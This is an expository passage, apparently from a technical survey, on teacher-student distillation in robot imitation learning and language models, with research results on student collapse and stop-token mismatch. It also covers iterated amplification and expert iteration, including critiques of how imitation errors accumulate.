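Their most realistic test was a driving simulation in which a child runs out from behind a parked truck in half the trials. The original teacher knew whether there was a child behind the truck and slowed down only when there was one. In the camera image, the two cases look the same until the child appears, and by then a learner that has copied the teacher's speed may be unable to stop. The adaptive method learned more slowly than plain copying, but it earned more reward and avoided the collisions.

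### Penalizing a teacher for being hard to copy

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, begin with a known limit on how far a learner can fall behind the teacher it copies:

teacher's total reward − learner's total reward ≤ [2√2 × r / (1 − γ)²] × √ε.

Here r is the largest possible reward for one step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. ε is an upper limit on the average disagreement between the two policies over the states the teacher visits. This disagreement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when both policies give every action the same probability.

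The limit is very loose. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, total rewards lie between −10 and 10, and the factor in front of √ε is about 283. The formula rules nothing out until ε drops below 0.005. Its use is to show that less disagreement allows a smaller gap. It also covers only the gap, and a teacher that did nothing useful could close that completely. Messikommer and colleagues therefore keep the task reward in the teacher's objective and subtract the disagreement:

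teacher's objective = task reward − λ × disagreement with the learner.

The method trains the teacher to improve this score in two ways. A penalty at every step discourages the teacher from going to places where the learner would act differently. A direct adjustment to the teacher's network also makes its actions more like the learner's wherever it is.

The teacher then stays fixed during an alignment phase, while the learner trains to match it on a sample of states for which the simulator has produced images. A third network learns to predict the learner's actions from the teacher's information, so the program can estimate how much the teacher and learner disagree without producing an image at every step.

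The two-door task shows what the weight λ does. Suppose the teacher and learner take turns, each doing the best it can by its own objective, until neither changes any more. They then earn the following average rewards:

| Weight λ on disagreement | Teacher's task reward | Learner's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| 2.1 or more | 1.00 | 1.00 |

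With no penalty, the teacher uses all its information, and the learner gains little from copying it. With a high enough penalty, the teacher ignores the prize's location and always opens the left door, which the learner can copy perfectly. The teacher loses 0.5 and the learner gains 0.25, which is worthwhile because only the learner will be deployed. With a penalty in between, they settle on a policy that is worse for the learner than always opening the left door, so a weak penalty can solve only part of the problem. A very strong penalty slows learning because it keeps the teacher close to the learner's current behavior. At λ = 10, the first exchange raises the learner's chance of opening the left door from 50% to only 51%.

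Messikommer and colleagues saw the same kind of sacrifice in a maze of lava. The teacher could tell lava from safe path, but the learner could not. The teacher also earned a small bonus for each new path cell. When trained without the penalty, it went through the maze, and its learner could not follow. Adding the penalty led the teacher to give up the bonuses and walk around the outside, and its learner reached the goal in every test run.

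They then tried two harder tasks in simulation. In one, a quadrotor had to fly past pillars. In the other, a robot arm had to open a drawer. In both cases the learner worked from camera images and the teacher from exact positions. These are the learners' success rates, with standard deviations across training runs where the comparison depends on them:

| Training method | Quadrotor | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
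| Behavioral cloning | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| DAgger | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Best of three other published methods | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| New method, teacher ignores learner | 0.38 ± 0.11 | 0.61 ± 0.18 |
| New method, teacher adapts to learner | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 0.88 ± 0.07 |

Only the last two rows isolate the effect of adapting the teacher. Much of the lead over DAgger comes from having the teacher and learner share the final layer of their networks, which is a separate feature of the method. For the quadrotor, the gain from adaptation is 0.08 over three training runs, which could be chance given how much the results vary. The drawer result is stronger, with a gain of 0.27 over five runs, but its exact size is unclear because the paper's text gives 0.77 instead of the table's 0.88 and reports a smaller improvement.

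The teachers' behavior is more convincing evidence than the quadrotor's success rate. A quadrotor teacher that receives the pillars' positions does not need a camera. Yet with adaptation, the average angle between the learner's camera and its direction of flight fell from 63 to 32 degrees, and the number of pillars that came into view rose from 2.6 to 3.5. In the drawer task, adapted teachers kept the arm from blocking the camera's view of the handle.

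These two tasks also show that a teacher can adapt to the learner without performing worse itself. Every quadrotor teacher succeeded more than 98% of the time, and every drawer teacher always succeeded. The adapted drawer teacher even earned more reward than the unadapted one. Messikommer and colleagues suggest this may be because it learned to grasp the handle without repeated attempts. When several methods work about equally well for the teacher, it may be able to choose one that the learner can follow without losing performance.

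In the drawer task, learners succeeded 74% of the time with no penalty on the teacher's reward, 95% with a light penalty and 81% with a penalty four times as heavy. Results at the heavier setting varied widely between runs, so the best weight is uncertain.

### What kind of compromise this is

In one respect, the robots fit the definition of a co-adapted compromise. On the lake, the teacher switched from crossing the ice to walking around it because of what the learner could not see. If the goal had been for the robot to move exactly as the teacher originally did, training would have failed.

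But the designers wanted the robot to reach the far side, and they kept the reward for this the same throughout. By that standard, the adapted teacher brought the learner closer to the target than the fixed one did. The compromise was over the method, whereas the publisher's raters came to accept 150 words when nothing else in the loop still pushed toward 100.

The idea of a teacher that adapts for the learner's benefit predates these papers. Li and colleagues trace their version to guided policy search, which Levine and Koltun introduced in 2013. In that method, an optimizer finds a simple controller for the robot's movements, and a neural network then learns to copy it. Li and colleagues add a step that resets the teacher to the learner's policy after each round.

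In the two-door task, suppose the teacher and learner both start by opening each door half the time. One round of training might raise the teacher's chance of opening the left door to 70% when the larger prize is there, and lower it to 40% when the smaller prize is on the right. The learner can't tell the two cases apart, so it copies the average and opens the left door 55% of the time. The teacher then restarts from 55% in both cases. Li and colleagues prove that, with exact updates, the learner improves just as if it had trained directly on the task reward. The teacher's extra information makes training easier without changing the learner's objective.

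In practice, the experiments worked better when the teacher could stay slightly ahead of the learner. On harder memory tasks, however, a teacher with too much freedom got so far ahead that the gap never closed. The paper reporting these experiments similarly criticizes adaptive asymmetric DAgger for having no explicit step that pulls the teacher back. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to text by rewarding a better-informed teacher for success while keeping it close to the learner.

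### Leaving the teacher as it is

A less intrusive option is to change only the experience that the teacher and learner train on. In *Learn to Teach*, Wu, Nal and colleagues trained a teacher and a learner for a walking robot at the same time, with both adding to a shared pool of experience. This needed half as many samples as training one after the other, and the learner then walked on gravel, sand, grass and slopes outside the simulator.

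Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers*, argue against modifying the teacher at all, because a teacher that departs from its own best policy performs worse. In their main task, an object is in one of three drawers. The teacher knows which one and opens it directly, while the learner has to search. They point out that DAgger makes this worse, because each round adds more contradictory labels for the same view and the learner ends up hesitating between drawers.

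Two proposed methods use a fixed teacher more selectively. CritiQ queries the teacher for a label only when the learner is about to enter a situation the teacher's demonstrations do not cover. ReTRy trains the learner on the task reward and uses the teacher only to provide useful starting points. The teacher continues from states the learner has reached, and the learner later practices from the states the teacher passes through.

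On a real robot, ReTRy found the object in all 12 trials and CritiQ in about two thirds of them. DAgger had failed completely in simulation. Twelve trials are few, and a method with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all of them about one time in twenty. Kim and colleagues compared their methods with behavioral cloning, DAgger and plain reinforcement learning, but not with an adapted teacher, so the experiment doesn't show whether their methods work better than adapting the teacher.

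This result does weaken the case that the teacher has to compromise. The paper's objection to adapted teachers is less persuasive, because a drop in the teacher's own performance matters only if someone intends to use it. Although the paper's teacher never changed, the successful learner still did not behave like it. The learner opened the drawers one after another, which the teacher had no reason to do. It needed a different method because it could not see into the drawers, and ReTRy found a good one by training on the reward.

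## Language model distillation from a separate teacher

A robot teacher that receives the exact position of every object can usually work out a good action in any state the learner reaches. A language model that corrects another language model has less information, because it receives only text, and in on-policy distillation the student has written most of that text. Developers usually keep the teacher frozen while the student learns, but its corrections still depend on what the student writes.

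### The correction at each word

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, write the objective as

loss = average over student responses of Σₜ KL(Sₜ ‖ Tₜ).

Sₜ and Tₜ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token at position t, after the problem and everything the student has written so far. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also measured disagreement between robot teachers and learners:

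KL(S ‖ T) = Σ over tokens of S × ln(S / T).

Suppose the problem asks for the average speed of a train that covers 120 km in 2 hours, and the student writes "Multiply 120 by 2 to get 240." For the first word, the student gives "Multiply" a probability of 0.6 and "Divide" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The disagreement is about 0.75, and training moves the student toward "Divide". For the last word, given "Multiply 120 by 2 to get", both models give "240" nearly all the probability, so the disagreement is close to zero even though the correct speed is 60 km per hour.

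Many developers save computation by scoring only the token that the student wrote. The correction is then ln T − ln S, which is −1.8 for "Multiply" and would have been +0.8 for "Divide". This correction is policy-dependent, like the trainer's praise for the delivery robot, because it shrinks to zero for "Divide" once the student's probability for that token reaches the teacher's 0.9.

The example also shows why a frozen teacher's corrections can still change. The teacher always gives the same probabilities after the same text, but it predicts the next word after whatever the student has written, so the student's text determines which of those probabilities the student learns from.

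The student's text also changes during training. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) kept a set of passages that a student had written before training and remeasured the disagreement between student and teacher on them. After 40 training steps, the disagreement had fallen from 0.774 to 0.448. By then, the student's probability of writing the passage had also fallen for 99% of them, so the student was shifting to other text before it fully agreed with the teacher on the old passages.

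### How well a teacher continues a student's text

To measure the effect on teachers, Zhang and colleagues had a student write one attempt at each problem in five sets of math competition questions. The teacher received the problem and the opening of the attempt and wrote 16 endings, and a program checked the final answers. One teacher, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, was paired with its own base version as the student. The other, a 7-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, was paired with a 1.5-billion-parameter student.

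| Share of the student's attempt given to the teacher | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.99% | 46.63% |
| 25% | 32.76% | 40.32% |
| 50% | 28.91% | 37.08% |
| 75% | 24.82% | 37.73% |
| 90% | 22.36% | 36.51% |
| Student working alone | 12.49% | 29.58% |

The last row is a useful comparison because a model that continues its own attempts has the same average accuracy as when it writes the whole answer without interruption. Qwen3-4B leads its student by 48.5 points when it starts from scratch, but by only 9.9 when it continues from near the end of the student's attempts.

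Zhang and colleagues caution that they ran no control in which the teacher continued its own text, so they cannot separate the effect of the student's writing from that of a long context or a hard continuation. The argument about the student's average partly makes up for the missing control. It applies to the teacher too, which should average about 61% when it continues its own attempts, so starting halfway through an attempt is not enough to cause the drop. It is still unclear whether the student's mistakes or its unfamiliar way of writing caused the drop. Testing that would require text of similar length and correctness from an unrelated model.

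Two other studies suggest that the student's mistakes lower the teacher's accuracy. In *O²PD*, Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a student and a teacher continue each other's work on a set of math problems. The teacher's accuracy fell as the student's opening got longer, while the student's accuracy rose as the teacher's opening got longer, so another model's text is not harmful in itself. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that when the student's attempt was wrong, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly as the opening taken from that attempt got longer. The paper therefore proposes distilling the whole response when the student succeeds and only its beginning when the student fails.

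The decline can begin early. *Less is More* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a teacher solved 65.3% of a standard set of math problems alone, 62.7% when continuing from 100 tokens of student text, and 51.75% when continuing from 300. The student alone solved 50.95%. The paper attributes the drop to the teacher no longer solving the problem and falling back on completing text, as it learned to do in its earliest training. The drop is consistent with that, but it would also occur if the teacher kept trying to solve the problem and did not detect the student's errors.

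These tests all measure whether the teacher reaches a correct answer, but distillation uses the teacher's next-word probabilities. A teacher could point out a bad step and still fail to finish the problem, so falling accuracy is only indirect evidence that its corrections have become worse.

### Late corrections

In *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) examined the corrections that a 30-billion-parameter teacher gave a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Late in a response, the average correction was still about −0.3, so the teacher's predictions still differed from the student's. But the corrections varied much less from one token to the next than they had earlier, so they gave the student less information about what to change.

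They then stopped the corrections at a different point in each response. At every position, their program takes the student's four most likely tokens and measures how strongly the teacher favors its first choice among them over its second. It averages this margin over each sentence and stops where a statistical test finds a lasting drop. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks changed as follows:

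| Corrections used | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original student) | 24.9% |
| Whole response | 36.8% |
| Up to a cutoff taken from another response | 38.0% |
| Up to the best fixed cutoff | 39.4% |
| Up to the drop in the teacher's margin | 40.1% |

A fixed cutoff of 4,096 tokens, which doesn't require measuring the teacher's margin, achieves 2.6 of the 3.3 points of improvement over full-length distillation. The comparison with shuffled cutoffs suggests that where the cut falls also matters.

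Zhou and colleagues went further and trained only on the first 100 tokens or fewer. This beat full-length distillation in all nine pairs of models in their main comparison, even against the best result that full-length training reached at any point. But when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small set of added ones, full-length distillation won in one of two pairs, by 58.2% to 56.2%.

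A student can improve on text it receives no corrections for, because the opening of a response often determines the rest. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the first 100 tokens set up the geometry and identified the key relationship, and the last 100 carried out routine algebra. After the student trained on openings alone, its disagreement with the teacher on later tokens also fell by 30 to 40%.

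Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, describe a tradeoff in training models that use tools over several turns. The teacher may be unreliable on the student's own histories, but its reliable corrections on teacher histories may concern situations that the student will never reach. Their method has the student act from points in recorded teacher histories, mostly early ones, where the two models have had less time to diverge. It beat ordinary on-policy distillation in math when the gap between the models was wide and roughly matched it in search tasks, where the teacher handled the student's histories well.

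### Training the teacher on the student's beginnings

Instead of discarding the late corrections, Zhang and colleagues try to improve them. Their method has four steps:

1. The untrained student writes four attempts at each problem. A program keeps one at random and cuts it off at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length.
2. The teacher writes eight continuations from that point, and a program checks their final answers.
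3. Reinforcement learning makes the teacher more likely to write continuations that reach the right answer. It does not train the teacher on the student's part of the text, so the teacher does not learn to write like the student.
4. The developers freeze the teacher and run ordinary on-policy distillation, in which the student writes new attempts.

The robot teachers that adapted to their students gave up some of their own reward to be easier to copy. The language model teacher gets no reward for agreeing with the student, and it may abandon the student's approach completely as long as it reaches the right answer. It adapts to the situations in which it has to help, but the standard stays fixed because answers are checked for correctness.

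The students' average accuracy on the five competition sets was:

| Teacher and student | Before distillation | Original teacher | Teacher trained further on plain problems | Teacher trained on student beginnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and its base version | 12.49% | 31.52% | 31.97% | 35.30% |
| DeepSeek 7B and DeepSeek 1.5B | 29.58% | 30.20% | 32.36% | 33.23% |
| JustRL 1.5B and DeepSeek 1.5B | 29.58% | 41.97% | not run | 42.79% |

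The fourth column shows control teachers, which received the same kind of training with the same number of updates but started every problem without any student text. In the first pairing, this extra practice barely helped the student, so nearly all of the 3.78-point gain came from the teacher's practice on student text. In the second, the extra practice produced 2.16 of the 3.03 points. The third pairing has no control because its teacher had already received reinforcement learning on plain problems.

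Zhang and colleagues ran each setting only once and do not regard the 0.82-point gain in the third pairing as established. The gain is also uneven, since the student gained 4.6 points on one competition set and lost 5.3 on another. The 0.87-point advantage over plain practice in the second pairing deserves the same caution. The first pairing provides the best evidence for the method.

It also shows that a model can become a better teacher without getting better at the task. After adaptation, Qwen3-4B's accuracy when working alone fell from 60.99% to 54.39%, but its accuracy when continuing from halfway through a student's attempt rose from 28.91% to 49.88%. The DeepSeek teacher improved on both measures.

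The adapted teacher can become outdated because distillation changes how the student writes. A second round used beginnings from the improved student and raised the first pairing's result to 36.57%. Both models also received more training in that round, so the new beginnings may not explain the gain.

A different approach leaves the teacher alone and moves the target toward the student. Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation*, train the student toward

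target ∝ T × S^β,

which is high only for tokens that both models find likely. This resembles the coach of He, Eisner and Daume, who showed the learner actions it was already inclined to take. Jang and colleagues similarly reduce β to zero during training, and in their tests this always worked better than keeping it fixed. On grade-school math problems, the student reached 39.9%, compared with 35.1% for ordinary on-policy distillation.

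If β stayed fixed, a target that leans toward the student would lead it to exaggerate the teacher's preferences rather than settle halfway between the teacher and its old habits. Setting S equal to the target gives S ∝ T^(1/(1−β)), which does not depend on the student's starting point. With β at 0.5, a teacher that splits its probability 60 to 40 between two words would produce a student that splits it about 69 to 31.

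### What successful students gain

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, rewrite the disagreement at each position as

KL(S ‖ T) = −(average of ln T over the student's choices) − (entropy of S).

Entropy measures how widely the student spreads its probability. To lower its disagreement with the teacher, the student must write tokens that the teacher gives a high probability while keeping some variety. The teacher's log-probability therefore works like a reward, and the teacher works like a reward model that scores text it may never write itself.

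A learner can only earn a reward for something it tries. Cui and colleagues tested whether distillation taught the student to solve new problems by collecting 256 attempts at each of 90 competition problems, before and after training. The trained student did much better with a single attempt per problem, but the original student caught up as the number of attempts grew. For each problem that only the trained student had solved, they drew another 768 attempts from the original and checked the solutions by hand. After this, no problem remained that only the trained student could solve. Distillation had raised the success rate on 84 to 91% of the problems that the original could already solve.

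The search deliberately gave extra attempts only to the original student, so it can support the claim that no new solutions appeared, but it exaggerates how many the trained student lost. The choice of teachers also limits the result. Both started as the same model as the student and then received reinforcement learning, so they may have had few new solutions for the student to learn. A teacher that solves many problems the student cannot solve would provide a harder test of the claim.

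There is also a mathematical reason to expect the student to learn little that is new. The measure of disagreement between student and teacher multiplies each word's term by the student's probability of writing that word, so a word the student almost never writes receives almost no correction, however much the teacher favors it. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined positions where the teacher's first choice was not among the student's 16 most likely tokens. The student typically gave that choice a probability of about 0.0002. The student could still learn from such words when trained on them directly, without waiting for it to write them. This raised average accuracy from 6.9% to 18.3%, while ordinary on-policy distillation left it at 6.9%.

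### Collapse under a fixed teacher

In another of Cui and colleagues' settings, Qwen3-4B taught a base model with 1.7 billion parameters. They compared what each model wrote when working alone:

| Model | Accuracy | Responses cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

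The training loss converged as smoothly as in the successful settings, but the teacher's scores showed signs of the failure before training began. Cui and colleagues ranked the student's pre-training responses by how favorably the teacher scored them. In a successful setting, the highest-ranked responses were more often correct and tended to be shorter. In this setting, they were longer, more repetitive, and almost never correct, and training then made such responses common.

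The train example suggests how a teacher can favor text that it never writes. The best prediction after "Multiply 120 by 2 to get" is "240", but once the same sentence has appeared sixteen times, the best prediction is that it will appear again. Yu and colleagues found that sixteen repetitions reduced the disagreement between student and teacher by a factor of 63. One student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. When they let a teacher take over from looping students, the teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases.

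That explains why loops go uncorrected, but not why the student keeps writing long enough to enter one. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, studied the same pair of models and found that the student and teacher used different stop tokens, the special tokens that language models write to end a response. Whenever the student stopped, the teacher gave the student's stop token a low probability, and training made the student less likely to write it. The student almost never wrote the teacher's stop token either, because it gave that token a probability of about one in a hundred billion. The student's probability of stopping fell from around 0.8 to nearly zero.

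Letting either stop token end the response made no difference, because the corrections stayed the same. When Yang and colleagues counted all stop tokens as a single action in the loss, most of the excess length disappeared in three model families. The stop-token mismatch probably contributed to the collapse that Cui and colleagues saw.

That explanation is incomplete, because even with the correction, a student from a fourth family stopped ending its responses late in training. Yang and colleagues do not know why. In *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), leaving the final stop token out of the loss was also not enough to keep responses from growing longer.

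Cui and colleagues limited the damage by changing which responses the teacher scored, while keeping the teacher itself frozen. When they left responses that hit the length limit out of the loss, the student recovered, and its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. When they started from a student already trained on fixed example solutions, it never collapsed, and its accuracy reached 16.4%.

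### The teacher's scores and the teacher's behavior

A student would write like its teacher if it gave the same probabilities after every possible text, but training compares them only on text the student writes. Training also usually adjusts each token's probability without accounting for the token's effect on later text. The student can therefore agree more closely with the teacher by shifting toward text where agreement is easy. In one loop that Yu and colleagues analyzed, the median disagreement was 0.0004, and the two models' most probable next tokens always matched.

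Even when training does not collapse, a student can be as accurate as its teacher without behaving like it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's responses had a median length of about 1,150 tokens. A student that learned from the teacher's scores on whole responses wrote about 1,530 tokens, while one that learned from the teacher's scores on openings wrote about 380 and was slightly more accurate than the teacher.

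In Cui and colleagues' most successful setting, the student ended up close to its teacher's behavior. It solved 37.1% of problems, compared with the teacher's 39.3%, and its responses were nearly the same length, without severe repetition. Both started as the same model, so the student's text was probably familiar enough for the teacher to score accurately.

These outcomes differ from the drift in which a rater slowly comes to accept longer summaries, because the frozen teacher's standard could not change. Instead, the collapsed student came to produce text on which the teacher's fixed predictions favored what the student was already doing. A developer who tracked only the agreement between student and teacher would have seen it improve in both the successful run and the collapsed one. Comparing the answers, length and repetition in what both models write alone reveals the difference.

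## Iterated distillation, where the learner becomes the next teacher

Training a student on a separate teacher requires a model that is already better than the student. When developers have no such model, they can build the next teacher from the student. The teacher's standard can then change every round, and a mistake the student learns in one round can become part of the next round's corrections.

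### A person aided by copies of the model

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method of this kind for tasks too complicated for a person to do or judge. The method is called iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification. One of the paper's examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Nobody can reliably judge such a design at a glance, and finding out how well it works could take ten years. But a person can split the question into smaller ones about usefulness, cost and risks, and split those again until they reach questions such as how the average waiting times compare.

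Training repeats five steps:

1. A person receives a question and splits it into smaller questions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give the combined answer directly, without the person or the copies.
5. The improved model supplies the copies for the next round.

The first three steps are the amplification and the fourth is the distillation. At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions they could have answered alone. Once the model has learned those, its copies help the person answer slightly harder ones. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data.

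Each overseer is meant to be stronger than the model it trains, but it doesn't have to be much stronger. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from them. If every question splits in two, ten levels of splitting produce about a thousand small questions, and the final model would answer the original question in one step.

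This process alone defines a good answer. The person applies their values when combining the smaller answers, for example by deciding how much extra waiting a cheaper line is worth. The model is supposed to learn those values along with the skill.

### How small losses accumulate

The worry is that each distillation loses a little. One of the tasks that Christiano and colleagues used shows how this could add up. The model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after a given number of shuffles. To work out eight shuffles, the overseer asks a copy where four shuffles send the item, then asks where four more send it from there. Suppose each distillation spoils 1% of the answers at random, and an answer is right only if both of the answers it relies on are right:

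| Number of shuffles | Overseer's accuracy | Model's accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100% | 99.0% |
| 4 to 7 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| 8 to 15 | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| 16 to 31 | 86.9% | 86.0% |
| 32 to 63 | 74.0% | 73.2% |

The overseer does better than a model answering the same question alone, but by the last row more than a quarter of the answers are wrong. If each distillation introduced errors into only 0.1% of answers, the final accuracy would be about 97%.

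In the real experiment, accuracy also dropped slightly at each level, but not enough to stop the method from working. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five tasks, including the shuffles and finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned them almost as fast as one trained directly on the right answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions and combine answers, compared with tens of millions of right answers for ordinary training.

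However, the "person" was a program that always split questions in the same way. The simplest questions, such as where one shuffle sends an item, went to another program that always answered correctly. Because the training relied on these fixed rules and correct answers, the experiment could not show whether people can split up real problems, or whether their judgment would stay constant while the copies' answers changed. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, acknowledged that using a real person would introduce complications and left this for later.

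A wrong position after a shuffle is also easy to detect, unlike a slight change in how a model weighs cost against waiting time. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, accepts that a perfect imitation of a good person would have that person's values, but asks how quickly this assurance disappears as the imitation becomes less exact. He would trust a slightly less clever copy of the person, but not one that had only passed for that person in conversation, because it could have any flaw that people can't detect. He also doubts that good judgment about small pieces carries over to the whole if nobody involved understands the whole.

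In replies that Yudkowsky published with the critique, Christiano conceded that these are real difficulties. He did not expect perfect imitation but hoped that a stronger overseer could examine the weaker model for harmful side effects. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the copies inspect the model whenever its training target changes.

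Such inspections may miss errors that the copies share with the model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems with the same weights and training data may make more correlated mistakes than people do. If three copies vote and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

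### Games, where the rules keep score

Iterated amplification resembles an earlier method called expert iteration. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied expert iteration to the board game Hex. The learner is a neural network that picks moves quickly. Its teacher is a search program that looks many moves ahead, using the network's suggestions to decide which moves to explore. The network trains to imitate the search, and the improved network then makes the search stronger. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes this as a cycle of mutual improvement.

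AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used the same idea. It started from random play and learned only from games against itself. The program ran a search of 1,600 simulations before each move and trained its network to predict both the move the search selected and the eventual winner (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

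Distillation lost far more here than in the shuffle example. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone was rated 3,055. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The loss did not ruin the next round because the search tested the network's suggestions again, and the rules of Go determined who had won each finished game. If the network overrated a position, the games lost from that position corrected its estimate.

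They also determined what the network learned. Silver and colleagues trained a second network on human experts' moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero had learned to win, which sometimes meant playing differently from people.

Yudkowsky argues that amplification lacks this protection. He imagines a Go network that finds somewhat better moves when it runs for longer. A developer trains a second network to reach the first one's conclusions immediately, lets the second run for longer still, and repeats. If the extra running time stops improving the moves, the developer can't tell, because no game is ever scored. Christiano replies that people who could think for long enough would eventually reach good enough answers. Iterated amplification would then depend on human judgment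 to stay accurate, but the experiments replaced that judgment with a program.

In AlphaGo Zero, a new network also became the teacher, generating the self-play games, only if it won 55% of its games against the best earlier network. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, dropped this test and always used the latest network, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, so the test was not essential when the rules of Go determined the winner of every game.

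### When to replace a teacher made from the student

The timing matters more when correct answers affect training less directly. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studied a self-teacher, a teacher made from an earlier copy of the student. The student was Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and the main task was answering multiple-choice chemistry questions. The student wrote four responses to each training question. The teacher then gave its word-by-word probabilities for each response, as in ordinary on-policy distillation, but it also saw one of the other responses that had reached the right answer, if there was one. The answer key therefore affected the corrections only by determining which response the teacher saw.

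Guo and colleagues varied how often they copied the student into the teacher. They also tried a running average, in which the teacher moves a small part of the way toward the student at every step. After 100 steps, they tested the students on 210 new questions:

| How the teacher changed | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copied every step | No score, failed by step 10 |
| Copied every 2 steps | 0.225 |
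| Copied every 3 to 20 steps (six schedules) | 0.596 to 0.673 |
| Copied every 50 steps | 0.755 |
| Never changed | 0.697 |
| Running average, 10% per step | 0.645 |
| Running average, 4% per step | 0.713 |

When the teacher was replaced with a new copy of the student at every step, responses had grown past 8,000 tokens by step 10, and the researchers stopped the run at step 16 without testing it. Such a teacher differs from the student only in the extra response it sees. If the student begins to ramble, the teacher does too one step later, so it no longer corrects the rambling. An older copy still favors shorter responses and can pull the student back.

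Teachers that lag the student by the same amount on average can still respond differently to a temporary problem. The 50-step copies and the 4% running average are both about 24 steps behind on average. If the student behaves oddly for ten steps, about a third of the running average comes from the odd period by the end of it. A teacher copied every 50 steps is unaffected unless a copy falls within those ten steps, in which case it takes on the odd behavior in full.

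Guo and colleagues conclude that completely freezing the teacher between updates keeps training stable. The 100-step results alone support this only weakly. The 50-step schedule had replaced its teacher only once before the final step, and a teacher that never changed beat all six schedules that replaced theirs every 3 to 20 steps. The 50-step schedule beat the slower running average by about nine test questions.

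Training for 300 steps gave a clearer result, though not in favor of the 50-step schedule:

| How the teacher changed | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copied every 50 steps | 0.744 | 0.000 |
| Running average, 4% per step | 0.798 | 0.713 |
| Never changed | 0.738 | 0.725 |
| Copied every 50 steps, then frozen from step 100 | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Copied only after measured improvement | 0.809 | 0.806 |

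The first student in this table peaked at step 187 and had fallen to zero by step 189. Guo and colleagues trace the failure to step 150, when the student was copied to become the new teacher. The student was unstable at that point, with entropy nearly twice its average for the run, which means its predictions were unusually spread out. It later began producing repetitive text, and further copies passed this fault to the teacher, leaving no working teacher to correct the student.

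The run with a teacher frozen from step 100 supports this explanation. It used the same teacher without the later copies, and it did not collapse. That result comes from only one run, but the 50-step schedule collapsed in all three runs with different random seeds, between steps 189 and 230.

The most successful method copied the student only when three conditions held:

- At least 30 steps had passed since the last copy.
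- The average reward over the last five steps was more than 0.05 above its level at the last copy. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- The longest recent response was less than 3.2 times the average length.

The student was copied into the teacher at steps 45, 85 and 130. The reward never rose enough for a fourth copy, so the teacher stayed frozen for the remaining 170 steps, during which the student's accuracy rose from 0.752 to 0.806. Without the reward condition, training collapsed at step 218. Final accuracy was 0.731 without the waiting period and 0.771 without the length condition.

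The reward condition anchors the process because the answer key determines when the student may become the teacher. It also ensures that the teacher eventually stops changing. The reward cannot exceed 1 and each copy requires a gain of more than 0.05, so there can be fewer than 20 copies however long training lasts. The teacher is therefore a converging supervisor of the kind that Balakrishna and colleagues analyzed, except that each new version must also have scored better than the one before.

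Guo and colleagues tested only one model, on four tasks with checkable answers. The 50-step schedule also collapsed on biology questions, but not on physics or software tool use. Copying after measured improvement gave the best final score on all four tasks, but its lead over the running average in biology was 0.014, less than one question on the 50-question test. The method also needs a trustworthy measure of improvement, and the tasks that iterated amplification was meant for don't have one.

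### What repeated copying removes

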